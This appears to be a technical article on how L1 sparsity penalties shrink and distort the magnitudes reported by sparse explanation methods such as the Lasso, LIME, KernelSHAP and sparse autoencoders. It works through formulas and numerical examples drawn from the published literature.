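# Sparsity Penalties and the Accuracy of Magnitudes in Sparse Explanations

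## What a sparse explanation reports

A sparse explanation accounts for the behaviour of a machine-learning model, or for a difference between two datasets, with a short list of features and a number for each. A feature may be an input to the model, such as a patient's symptom or an applicant's income, or a concept that the model represents internally. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees three weighted entries from the patient's history. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Everything else in the record has a weight of zero and does not appear.

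The list is kept short so that readers can understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no user can make sense of a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if the user can inspect every weight. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, take the same view of a list of more than 100 changes. They assume that a shorter explanation is at least as easy to interpret as a longer one, but they do not test this on people because they consider it too expensive.

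Any such list reports which features matter and how much. The features with nonzero values are its support, and the sizes of those values are the magnitudes. An explanation can get the support right and the magnitudes wrong, or the reverse. Suppose four uncorrelated features have true effects of 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 on a prediction (the four-effect example). An explanation that lists only the first two, at 5 and 2, omits two real effects but has the remaining magnitudes exactly right. One that lists all four, at 4.1, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, has the full support in the right order, but every magnitude is too low.

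### What the number estimates

A magnitude can only be accurate with respect to some true quantity, and that quantity depends on the kind of explanation.

The flu weights are coefficients of a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, makes random variants of an input by deleting words or patches of an image, runs each variant through the complex model, and fits a linear model to the results, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. Each coefficient estimates how much the output changes, near that input, when a component is present rather than absent. For example, the word "prize" might add 0.3 to an email's spam score. The quantity being estimated is slightly ambiguous because someone has to decide how wide "near" is. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) found in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black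 Box* that local models of this sort can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

Wachter and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 did not get a loan but would have got it with £45,000. The magnitude is £15,000, which estimates the distance to the point where the decision flips. Anyone with access to the model can check this estimate by submitting the altered application.

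An explanation may also describe a correction, the amount to add to one dataset to make it resemble another. For example, "Compared with last winter, the kitchen is three degrees warmer, and no other room has changed" is a sparse correction. In the simplest version Kulinski and Inouye consider, each listed feature shifts by a constant, and the right constant is the difference between the feature's averages in the two datasets. When the comparison is between two models, the correction estimates how much more strongly one responds to a feature, or represents a concept, than the other.

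The remaining case is the activation of a latent, one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions). Each latent has its own direction, and its activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. The activation should estimate how strongly a concept is present in the model's state at that moment. This is the hardest of the four quantities to check. The directions are themselves learned in training, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, concedes that it is difficult to measure rigorously how far a concept is present even in a piece of text.

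### L0, L1, L2 and the penalty strength

Three measures of a list of numbers recur in this literature. L0 counts the nonzero values. *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the size of the support. L1 is the sum of the absolute values. L2 is the square root of the sum of squares, which is the ordinary length of a vector. For the four-effect example, L0 is 4, L1 is 8.1 and L2 is about 5.45. Halving every effect leaves L0 at 4 but reduces L1 to 4.05.

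L0, L1 and squared L2 favour different kinds of change. Suppose one explanation moves a single feature by 4 and another moves four features by 1 each. The L0 penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Squared L2 gives 16 and 4, so it favours many small changes. L1 gives 4 for both, so the smallest penalty usually comes from changing only the feature that affects the model's output most per unit and leaving the others unchanged. Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance for counterfactuals because a person can understand a change to two variables more easily than a slight change to all of them.

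All of this depends on units. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the scales of different features are rarely meaningfully comparable, and Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem. They asked what would have to be different for a neural network to predict an average first-year grade for a law student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48. With a plain squared L2 distance, the answer was an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. After they adjusted for the spread of each feature, the answer became an exam score of 33.1 and a grade-point average of 3.5. Their L1 distance therefore divides each change by the feature's typical deviation from its median.

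A method that wants both accuracy and brevity minimises a sum:

$$\text{misfit} + \lambda \times \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The factor λ sets the penalty strength. At zero, the method optimizes only fit, and as λ rises, the list gets shorter and the fit gets worse. A value of λ means little outside its own setting. Templeton and colleagues used 5 and note that this value is meaningful only given how they rescaled the model's activations. Some authors halve the squared error and others do not, which alone changes the effective strength of a given λ by a factor of two. Wachter and colleagues, like Kulinski and Inouye, multiply the misfit by λ instead, so in their formulas a larger λ means a weaker pull towards small changes.

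An estimated magnitude can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the estimates over many repetitions, and variance is the scatter of the estimates around their own average. If the true effect is 5 and three runs of a method return 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the variance is small and the bias is about −1. Runs of 3, 5 and 7 have a large variance, but their average shows no bias. LIME draws its variants at random, which alone gives its weights some variance. Averaging over more runs reduces this variance but not the bias. A penalty can still be worth having because the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and a penalty often reduces variance a lot while adding only modest bias.

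### Why L1 replaced counting

L0 is the natural penalty if the aim is a short list, but it is hard to optimize. With four features there are 16 possible supports, with 30 there are about a billion, and there are roughly 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) note in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* that choosing the best k features for a linear regression is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. L0 also gives no guidance to a method that improves its answer in small steps, because the count stays the same as a value falls from 5 to 0.001 and drops by one only when the value reaches zero.

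The L1 penalty is convex and has a slope everywhere except at zero. When it is added to the squared error of a linear model, every local minimum of the total is also a global minimum, so a solver that keeps reducing the total ends at an optimum. Linear regression with an L1 penalty is known as the Lasso, a name Robert Tibshirani gave it in 1996. The Lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero and runs fast on large problems, so it became the usual substitute for counting nonzero coefficients. Its known defect is that it also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

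An L0 method can either find the best fit with at most k features, or add a fixed penalty per feature to the error and minimise the total. If the L1 norm replaces the feature count, these two formulations give the same solutions for suitable settings. Tillmann and colleagues show with a two-feature example that this fails for L0. The squared error is 1 with no features, 0.8 with the best single feature and 0 with both. The single feature beats no features only if the penalty is below 0.2, but at any such penalty using both features is better still, so no penalty makes the best one-feature explanation optimal.

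Whether exact selection is computationally feasible depends on the number of features. Standard software could once handle only about 30. Bertsimas and colleagues used mixed-integer optimisation, which handles yes-or-no choices together with continuous values, and solved problems with hundreds of features and thousands of observations to proven optimality in minutes. With thousands of features, they found near-optimal answers in minutes, but proving optimality took hours. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) likewise says that such solvers can handle hundreds and even thousands of features. Exact selection therefore looks feasible for a surrogate for a short text, which has perhaps a few dozen candidate words, but not for a sparse autoencoder with millions of latents.

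### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token (a word or part of a word), a language model holds its intermediate results as a long vector of numbers called its activations. Single entries tend to respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept a direction that runs across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions.

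It has two layers. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a table of learned weights, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero. The outcome is a much longer vector, with one nonnegative activation per latent. The decoder then multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds everything up, along with a constant, to rebuild the original vector. For an original vector x, a rebuilt vector x̂ and latent activations fᵢ, training minimises

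$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over a large number of tokens. The squared error is the reconstruction loss, and the sum is the L1 penalty, since no activation is negative. One loophole needs closing. An SAE could halve an activation, double the length of its direction and so cut the penalty without altering the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, fix every direction at length one; Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) adopts the same formula.

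The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, and its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. This average is called the SAE's L0. Researchers report L0 as a measure of brevity, but they train with an L1 penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that an encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how active they are, and that only detection needs the penalty. Because the encoder does both in the same calculation, the penalty also affects the estimates. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes the result as the suppression of active features' magnitudes. The encoder's weights are fixed after training, so any bias they have learned affects every later reading. L1 is no longer the only choice of penalty. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*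 (2026) calls it typical but uses SAEs whose activation thresholds were trained with an approximate L0 penalty. Descriptions of the method still tend to start from L1, as *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) does.

### When the size matters

Sometimes the support alone is enough to judge a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A reader can see from these words that the classifier is unsound, even if their weights are inaccurate.

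In fault-finding, a ranking of features is often enough, because the engineer will check the most likely cause first and work down. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) scores explanations by whether the true cause is the top feature or among the top three. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tests proportions and rankings separately. One set of simulations checks whether methods recover each feature's contribution in the right proportion. Another, with 20 variables of which 10 matter, checks only whether those 10 rank highest. Explanations with shrunken magnitudes can still pass this second kind of test.

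When an explanation recommends a change, the size of that change must be accurate. Suppose an applicant earning £30,000 is told that £40,000 would be enough, but the model requires £45,000. If the applicant raises their income to £40,000, they will be refused again, even if the explanation was right to rank income as the main reason for the first refusal.

Thresholds are nearly as sensitive. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the latent for some dangerous concept passes 4. If the true strength is 5 but the encoder outputs 3.6, the alarm doesn't go off. Engineers who chose the threshold from equally shrunken readings would avoid this problem, provided the error is the same on every input.

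Comparisons across inputs depend on the same condition, and in SAEs the strength of an activation does seem to carry information. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. They could not tell whether a weak activation reflects the model's lower confidence, a looser association or a flaw in the SAE. Magnitude errors that varied across inputs would make these possibilities even harder to tell apart.

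Interventions use the magnitude directly. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is scaled to the observed maximum, so if the SAE underestimates that maximum, the intervention is weaker than "ten times" suggests. Underestimation also makes deletion less complete. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes a latent by setting its activation to zero and leaves unchanged the part of the model's state that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If an encoder underestimates a concept, some of the concept remains in that part after the deletion, and the latent will look less important to the model than it is.

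## How an L1 penalty shrinks the estimated values

For a linear model with uncorrelated features, the effect of an L1 penalty on each magnitude has an exact formula. Let z be the estimate for one feature that fits the data best without a penalty, and β the value that the penalised method reports instead. The method minimises

$$\tfrac12(z-\beta)^2+\lambda|\beta|$$

Take z to be positive. For β above zero, the slope of this total is β − z + λ, which equals zero at β = z − λ. This solution exists only if z is larger than λ. If z is smaller, the total rises whichever way β moves from zero, so the minimum is at zero itself. A negative z gives the mirror image. In all cases the result is

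$$\hat\beta=\operatorname{sign}(z)\cdot\max(|z|-\lambda,\,0)$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) derives it for the Lasso with uncorrelated features and notes that Donoho and Johnstone had proposed the same rule for recovering a function from noisy measurements.

An L1 penalty shrinks the estimate at any positive λ, however good the data. The squared error is lowest at β = z, so a small step from z toward zero barely raises it, while the penalty falls in proportion to the step. With z = 5 and λ = 0.5, moving β from 5 to 4.9 adds 0.005 to the misfit and takes 0.05 off the penalty. Each further step adds more to the misfit, and at 4.5 the next small step would add as much as it takes off the penalty. The gap between z and the estimate would still be 0.5 if z were 50, because the penalty has the same slope at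 every size. Fan and Li's *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* describes the L1 estimate as shifted by a constant λ.

Tibshirani does not halve the squared error, so minimising (z − β)² + λ|β| gives a shift of λ/2. The SAE objective in the previous section also has no ½, but the formulas below all include one.

At λ = 0.5, the effects 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 in the four-effect example become 4.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0. The first three each lose 0.5, which is 10%, 25% and 62.5% of their true values, and the last disappears. This also distorts the relative sizes, raising the ratio of the first effect to the third from 6.25 to 15. Scaling the estimates up to restore the original total of 8.1 does not correct the relative sizes. It gives about 5.8, 1.9 and 0.4, so the largest effect is now too high and the third is still about half its true size.

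λ sets both the cut-off below which estimates become zero and the amount subtracted from the rest. If λ is set to 0.5 to remove noise of up to that size, the penalty also takes 0.5 off every real effect, unless a later step re-estimates the magnitudes without the penalty.

### Correlated features

With correlated features, the loss depends on which other features are in the support and on the signs of their effects. Let Σ be the correlation matrix of the features in the support, β* their true effects, and s the vector of their signs, each +1 or −1. If there is no noise and the features outside the support have no real effect, the misfit is ½(β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*). Setting the slope of the total to zero gives Σ(β̂ − β*) + λs = 0, and therefore

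$$\hat\beta-\beta^*=-\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1}s$$

The formula holds as long as every estimate keeps the sign of its true effect. When the features are uncorrelated, each estimate shrinks toward zero by λ. Fan and Li derive a large-sample bias term of the same form for penalised models in general, including logistic regression. There, the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients, replaces Σ.

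For two features with correlation ρ, an L1 penalty with weight λ shrinks each estimate by λ/(1 + ρ) if the effects have the same sign and by λ/(1 − ρ) if they have opposite signs. With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the estimates shrink by 0.28 and 2.5 respectively. When the effects have the same sign, the features' contributions to the prediction usually add, so shrinking both coefficients changes the prediction a lot. When the signs are opposite, the contributions mostly cancel, so both coefficients can shrink a long way, reducing the penalty, before the prediction changes much.

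True effects of 5 and −4 would come out as 2.5 and −1.5. For effects of 5 and −2, the formula would make the second estimate positive, so it no longer applies. The Lasso drops the second feature and estimates 2.9 for the first, which is 2.1 below its true effect. The penalty's ordinary shift accounts for 0.5 of that gap. The other 1.6 is the part of the dropped feature's effect that the first feature now carries because the two are correlated.

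Fan and Li give what looks like an example of this in real data. They modelled the survival of 981 burn patients from age, sex, burn area and oxygen level, including squares and products of these variables. Best-subset selection gave coefficients of about −12 for age, −7 for the logarithm of burn area and 9.8 for their product. The Lasso set the first two to zero and the product to 0.36, and gave −1.71 and −2.67 to the squares of age and burn area. A product usually correlates with the variables that form it, so an L1 penalty most reduces large coefficients of opposite sign on such terms. The true effects are unknown, but the two methods give different accounts of the same patients.

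When the two effects share a sign, the distortion is more regular. In a noise-free example with effects of 6 and 3, Tibshirani found that the Lasso shrinks both estimates by equal amounts until the smaller reaches zero, so 6 and 3 become 5 and 2, then 4 and 1. This pattern holds at every correlation from 0 to 0.9, and the correlation changes only how much a given λ shrinks the estimates.

With three or more features, a penalty can raise a magnitude. Suppose three features each have an effect of 2, and the third has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives 1.29, 1.29 and 2.36. The third feature can partly replace both of the others, so a small increase in its value allows larger decreases in theirs. The penalty therefore shrinks the L1 norm as a whole, but when features are correlated, a single value may be too high.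 Tibshirani also shows that with more than two correlated features, a Lasso estimate can have the opposite sign to the unpenalised one.

### Units and scaling

An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the coefficients, and each coefficient depends on the unit of its feature. An income effect of 0.3 per thousand pounds is 0.0003 per pound. If the analyst enters income in pounds, the coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty barely shrinks it.

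The usual remedy is standardisation, which divides each feature by its standard deviation, but other scalings are in common use. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive the consequences for uncorrelated features. Suppose a feature has variance v, and the analyst divides it by some number d before fitting and afterwards converts the coefficient back to the original units. With n observations and no noise, their solution amounts to a loss of

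$$\frac{\lambda d}{n v}$$

Without scaling (d = 1), each feature loses an amount inversely proportional to its variance. With standardisation, the amount is inversely proportional to the feature's standard deviation. Every feature loses the same amount in its original units only if d equals the variance.

This matters most for rare yes-or-no features. For example, suppose two symptoms each have a true effect of 1, but one is present in half of all patients and the other in 1%. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.0099. If λ is set so that the common symptom's estimate shrinks by 0.1, the rare symptom's estimate shrinks by about 0.5 with standardisation. Without standardisation, the shrinkage would be 2.5, which exceeds the full effect, so the rare symptom would disappear from the list. A reader would conclude that the rare symptom matters less to the prediction for a patient who has it, although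 the two effects are equal.

Larsson and Wallin checked this in a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features. Twenty of the features had a true effect of 1, and these ranged from evenly balanced to 99% ones. Without scaling, the estimate for the most unbalanced feature was consistently zero. Dividing each feature by its variance counteracted the bias but made the estimates for unbalanced features vary much more, since only a handful of observations are informative about them.

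On real data, the choice of scaling can change which features appear in the explanation and how large their coefficients are. Larsson and Wallin fitted the Lasso to the triazines chemical dataset, choosing λ by cross-validation (testing each candidate value on held-out data). The five features with the largest coefficients under standardisation all had coefficients of zero under max-abs scaling, which divides each feature by its largest absolute value. In a housing dataset, the same change in scaling moved one coefficient from −0.99 to −0.34 and another from 2.8 to 3.1.

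No scaling is neutral when yes-or-no and continuous features are used together. Leaving an evenly balanced yes-or-no feature at 0 and 1 while standardising the continuous ones means treating one flip as comparable to a change of four standard deviations. Larsson and Wallin use two standard deviations instead, following a suggestion by Andrew Gelman, and advise basing the figure on knowledge of the data where possible.

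### Ridge regression and the elastic net

Ridge regression replaces the L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty. Minimising ½(z − β)² + ½λ₂β² gives z/(1 + λ₂), so with uncorrelated features every estimate shrinks by the same percentage. The slope of the squared penalty shrinks towards zero as β does, so no estimate reaches zero. The elastic net uses both penalties, and for uncorrelated features it applies soft thresholding and then divides by 1 + λ₂. The table compares these methods on the four-effect example, with λ = 0.5 for the L1 penalty and λ₂ = 0.25 for the squared penalty. The last row shows best-subset selection, which for uncorrelated features leaves every estimate above a cut-off (here 0.5) unchanged.

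| Method | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | First ÷ third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 15 |
| Ridge | 4 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 6.25 |
| Elastic net | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0 | 15 |
| Best subset | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.25 |

Ridge preserves the proportions but does not shorten the list. The elastic net shortens the list, but it distorts the proportions just as the Lasso does and shrinks every value further than the Lasso. A common correction multiplies the elastic net's estimates by 1 + λ₂, which in this example gives exactly the Lasso's values.

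The case for the elastic net rests on correlated features. Zou's *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists two situations in which the Lasso can do badly: highly correlated predictors, and far more predictors than observations. Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice, with a joint effect of 5. At λ = 0.5, the Lasso's objective is the same whether it assigns 4.5 to one copy and 0 to the other or 2.25 to each, so the reported split is arbitrary. The elastic net adds a squared penalty, which is smallest for an even split, so it assigns both copies the same value. The list then shows both copies, though neither number is the effect of the underlying quantity. Ridge also no longer shrinks all coefficients by the same proportion when features are correlated. Tibshirani notes that it pulls the coefficients of correlated features towards each other, and that one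 of them can rise slightly as the penalty increases.

Fan and Li proposed three requirements for a penalty based on such comparisons. It should give a nearly unbiased estimate when the true effect is large, and it should set small estimates to exactly zero. The estimate should also change continuously with the data, so that a tiny change in the data cannot make it jump.

Their condition for unbiasedness concerns the slope of the penalty. For a nonzero estimate, setting the slope of the total to zero gives

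$$|z| = |\hat\beta| + p'(|\hat\beta|)$$

where p′ is the slope of the penalty at the estimated size. The estimate therefore falls short of z by exactly that slope. If the slope drops to zero for large values, large effects escape shrinkage. The L1 penalty's slope is λ everywhere, so the Lasso fails this requirement at every size. Ridge fails it by a growing amount, because its slope increases with β, and it also produces no zeros. Best-subset selection meets the first two requirements but not continuity. With a cut-off of 0.5, an estimate of 0.49 becomes 0 and one of 0.51 stays at 0.51.

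Among penalties of the form λ|β|^q, only L1 gives both exact zeros and estimates that vary continuously with the data, but it also shifts the nonzero estimates toward zero by a constant amount. SCAD, which Fan and Li proposed, is one of several penalties that level off for large values.

### When shrinkage lowers the total error

The main argument for accepting the bias is that real estimates contain noise. Suppose only one of 20 uncorrelated candidate features has an effect, of size 5, and each unpenalised estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, the expected squared error is 1 per feature and 20 in total. Soft thresholding with λ = 1 reduces it to about 0.15 for each of the 19 irrelevant features, because it sets most of their estimates to zero and shrinks the rest. The total falls to about 4.9.

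For the one real effect, the expected squared error doubles from 1 to 2, because subtracting a constant adds a bias of −1 and leaves the scatter of the estimate unchanged. The whole gain comes from features that should not be on the list, while the estimate for the feature the reader cares about becomes less accurate. Ridge instead multiplies every estimate by a factor below one, which also reduces the scatter of the estimates for large effects.

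Whether shrinkage reduces error depends on the true effects and the noise. Tibshirani simulated small datasets of 20 observations and eight correlated features. When a single feature had an effect of 5, the median error was 2.89 for ordinary least squares (the fit without a penalty), 0.89 for the Lasso and 0.64 for best-subset selection. When all eight features had an effect of 0.85 and the noise was somewhat stronger, the median error was 6.50 for least squares, 4.87 for the Lasso and 9.05 for best-subset selection, while ridge regression had the lowest at 2.30.

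Fan and Li varied the noise while using eight features, three of which had effects, fixed at 3, 1.5 and 2. With 40 observations and strong noise, the Lasso's median error was 63% of that of least squares, compared with 68% for best-subset selection. With a third of the noise, the Lasso stayed at 63% while best-subset selection fell to 54%. With 60 observations, the Lasso was at 65% and best-subset selection at 46%. As the data improve, there is less variance for the Lasso to remove, and its bias accounts for more of the remaining error.

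The same paper separates scatter from bias. In the linear simulation with 60 observations, the Lasso's estimate of the first coefficient had almost the same standard deviation as best-subset selection's (0.164 against 0.163). In a logistic regression with 200 observations, the Lasso had less scatter than SCAD (0.31 against 0.57), but its overall error was twice as high (53% of the unpenalised error against 26%). Fan and Li conclude that the Lasso's biases must be large.

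Shrinkage also has a Bayesian defence. Tibshirani points out that the Lasso estimate is the most probable set of coefficients if one assumes, before seeing the data, that effects follow a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. For someone who holds that belief, shrinkage is part of a reasonable inference. But the estimate then combines evidence with prior belief, so a reader who takes it for a measurement will still underestimate the size of the effect.

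### What the error bounds guarantee

Lasso theory contains reassuring results about accuracy. Suppose that a of K candidate features have nonzero effects, there are n observations, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Bellec (2018), in *The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso*, reviews bounds which imply that, with a suitable λ and limited correlations, the mean squared prediction error is at most of order

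$$\frac{\sigma^2\,a\log K}{n}$$

When the correlations are mild, a bound of the same order holds for the sum of the coefficients' squared errors. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so doubling the candidates from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by about 10%. SGShift, a method covered later that explains distribution shift, relies on a bound of this kind.

Such a bound limits the sum of squared errors, and a systematic error can account for all of that sum. For standardised, uncorrelated features, the theory sets λ so that each coefficient shifts by slightly more than σ√(2 log K)/√n. If all *a* of the real effects are too low by that amount, their squared errors add up to about 2σ²a log K/n, which is already of the same order as the bound.

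Bellec proves that this happens. When every nonzero effect is larger than the shift, the features in the support are close to uncorrelated and λ is large enough to suppress the noise, there is at least a one-in-three chance that the Lasso's error consists almost entirely of the shift. Its predictions are then much closer to those of the shrunken coefficients than to those of the true ones. Bellec also shows that, for any positive λ and any support, some set of effects gives an expected error of at least about λ√a divided by a constant. This constant equals 1 for uncorrelated features and falls as correlations grow, so correlation raises the minimum error. For two features with ρ = 0.8 and opposite effects, the minimum rises by a factor of about 2.2. A much smaller λ does not solve the problem, because noise in the irrelevant features then increases the total error.

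The shift approaches zero as the sample grows, but no faster than the sampling error does. The standard error of one unpenalised coefficient in this setting is σ/√n, so with 1,000 candidates the shift is about 3.7 standard errors at any sample size. With σ = 1 and 10,000 observations, the shift is 0.037, which is negligible for an effect of 5. But an interval of two standard errors on either side of the shrunken estimate would still miss the true value about 96% of the time.

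Fan and Li showed that the Lasso's error can fall as fast as 1/√n only if the shift falls at least that fast. But their result that irrelevant features drop out reliably and the remaining estimates are as good as if the support had been known requires the shift to fall more slowly. No choice of λ satisfies both conditions, so they conjectured that the Lasso cannot achieve this result.

The upper bound on the total error assumes a λ matched to the noise level, and with such a λ the shift shrinks as the data grow. An analyst who wants a short list instead chooses λ by how many features remain. Reducing the four-effect example to two features requires a λ of at least 0.8. The two remaining effects are then estimated at no more than 4.2 and 1.2, and more data will not bring these estimates closer to 5 and 2.

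## Sparse attributions for a single prediction

A method can avoid the shift that an L1 penalty causes by using the penalty only to choose features, then estimating their effects again without it. The published version of LIME and KernelSHAP both do this. ContextCite, which traces a language model's answer to its sources, reports the penalised coefficients. However, when effects are estimated again, the estimates for the kept features can include part of the effect of the dropped ones.

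### LIME

LIME's surrogate has one yes-or-no input for each component, such as a word or an image patch. Ribeiro and colleagues make each variant by randomly drawing how many components to keep, and then which ones. A variant at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The user sets a maximum of K features. The paper approximates the best K with K-Lasso, which takes the first K features to enter the Lasso model as the penalty weakens and then estimates their weights by least squares. The L1 penalty affects which features are selected, but the reported weights no longer contain its constant shift towards zero.

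The released LIME package works differently. According to its documentation, the default for lists of up to six features is forward selection, which adds one feature at a time. For longer lists, the package fits all features together and keeps those with the largest product of weight and input value. It runs a Lasso only on request. The version for tabular data lists ten features by default, so it uses the second method, which has no L1 penalty.

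The package's final fit is not plain least squares either. The code, of which Microsoft's debugging tool TensorWatch contains a copy (TensorWatch's *def explain_instance_with_data()*), uses ridge regression with a penalty of 1 unless the user supplies another model. How much this shrinks the weights depends on the amount of data near the input. Let W be the sum of the closeness weights and v the variance of a yes-or-no feature in the weighted sample. If the features are uncorrelated, ridge multiplies each weight by

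$$\frac{Wv}{Wv+1}$$

The tabular version draws 5,000 samples by default and sorts continuous features into quartiles, so a typical feature falls in the same quartile as the original in a quarter of the samples, and v is about 0.19. With an average closeness weight of 0.5, W is 2,500 and the loss is only about 0.2%. But if the analyst chooses a much smaller σ and the closeness weights add up to only 10, every reported effect falls by about 35%. Choosing a smaller σ to make an explanation more local can therefore make every feature look weaker, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

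Omitting features from the list causes a different error. Because the number of components kept varies between variants, a variant that contains one word is more likely to contain any other. For a long text, the correlation between any two words is about 1/3 before the closeness weights are applied. If the words have the effects in the four-effect example and the list includes only the first two, least squares adds a quarter of each omitted word's effect to each listed word, and the reported weights are about 5.28 and 2.28. With K words on the list, each receives 1/(K + 2) of the omitted effects, so ten words together receive five sixths. The closeness weights favour variants that keep most of the text, which lowers the correlation and therefore the share of the omitted effects that the listed words receive.

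For images, the package sets the maximum number of features to 100,000, so in practice it fits every patch and picks the top five only for display. Hiding the other patches can't distort the weights of the five shown, because every patch was included in the fit.

Users read LIME's weights as quantities. For example, a blog post in the LIME repository explains why a random forest assigned a newsgroup message to "atheism" with a probability of 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and the blog post says that removing both brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The package also returns the surrogate's R² (the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces) and its prediction for the original input. A large gap between that prediction and the model's own output suggests that the weights are unreliable, but the gap can also be small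 because errors cancel.

This does not necessarily hold for other implementations. Captum, an attribution library for neural networks, has a general LIME class, described in *Lime*, that accepts any interpretable surrogate and returns a representation of it, such as its coefficients. If the surrogate is a Lasso, those coefficients include the full shift caused by the penalty.

### KernelSHAP

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which one could add the features. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the model's average output. KernelSHAP estimates them with a weighted linear regression. It takes subsets of the features, fills in the missing ones from a background dataset, and records the model's output for each subset. With M features in total, a subset of size s gets the weight

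$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

This is infinite for the empty and the full subset, so the regression has to match the baseline and the prediction exactly.

KernelSHAP applies the L1 penalty through an option called l1_reg. The documentation of SHAP, the Python library that includes KernelSHAP, describes the option as regularisation for feature selection and the whole procedure as a "debiased lasso". The user can specify the number of features, set the penalty strength directly, or use a statistical criterion (AIC or BIC) to set it. In each case, the Lasso determines which features to include, but the reported values don't contain the shrinkage it causes.

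The coefficients must satisfy the sum rule, which means they add up to the prediction minus the baseline. The source code of the R package kernelshap imposes this rule as a constraint on the least-squares fit. One way to impose it is to write one coefficient as the required total minus all the others, then fit those others without the constraint. Telesens' *Kernel SHAP*, a tutorial, works through the algebra. If the regression contains only the selected features, their coefficients have to account for the whole difference, including the part that the dropped features caused.

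In the four-effect example, let the effects simply add up, with a baseline of zero, so that the prediction is 8.1. The exact Shapley values are then 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3. If the method keeps only the first two features, their values a and b must satisfy a + b = 8.1. Subsets with both features or neither do not help to determine a, because the surrogate gives 8.1 or 0 for them whatever a is. That leaves two groups of subsets:

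- With only the first feature present, the model's output is 5 plus whatever the dropped features add, and the surrogate gives a.
- With only the second present, the output is 2 plus whatever the dropped features add, and the surrogate gives 8.1 − a.

The dropped features add the same amount on average in both groups, so the best fit makes the average errors equal: 5 − a = 2 − (8.1 − a). This gives a = 5.55 and b = 2.55. The fit adds half of the missing 1.1 to each kept feature, overstating the first by 11% and the second by 27.5%.

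The table compares this with the other ways of reporting two features.

| Procedure | First (true: 5) | Second (true: 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso coefficients, λ = 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Least squares on the two kept features, uncorrelated samples | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| The same with LIME's sampling, without closeness weights | 5.28 | 2.28 | 7.55 |
| KernelSHAP with two features | 5.55 | 2.55 | 8.1 |

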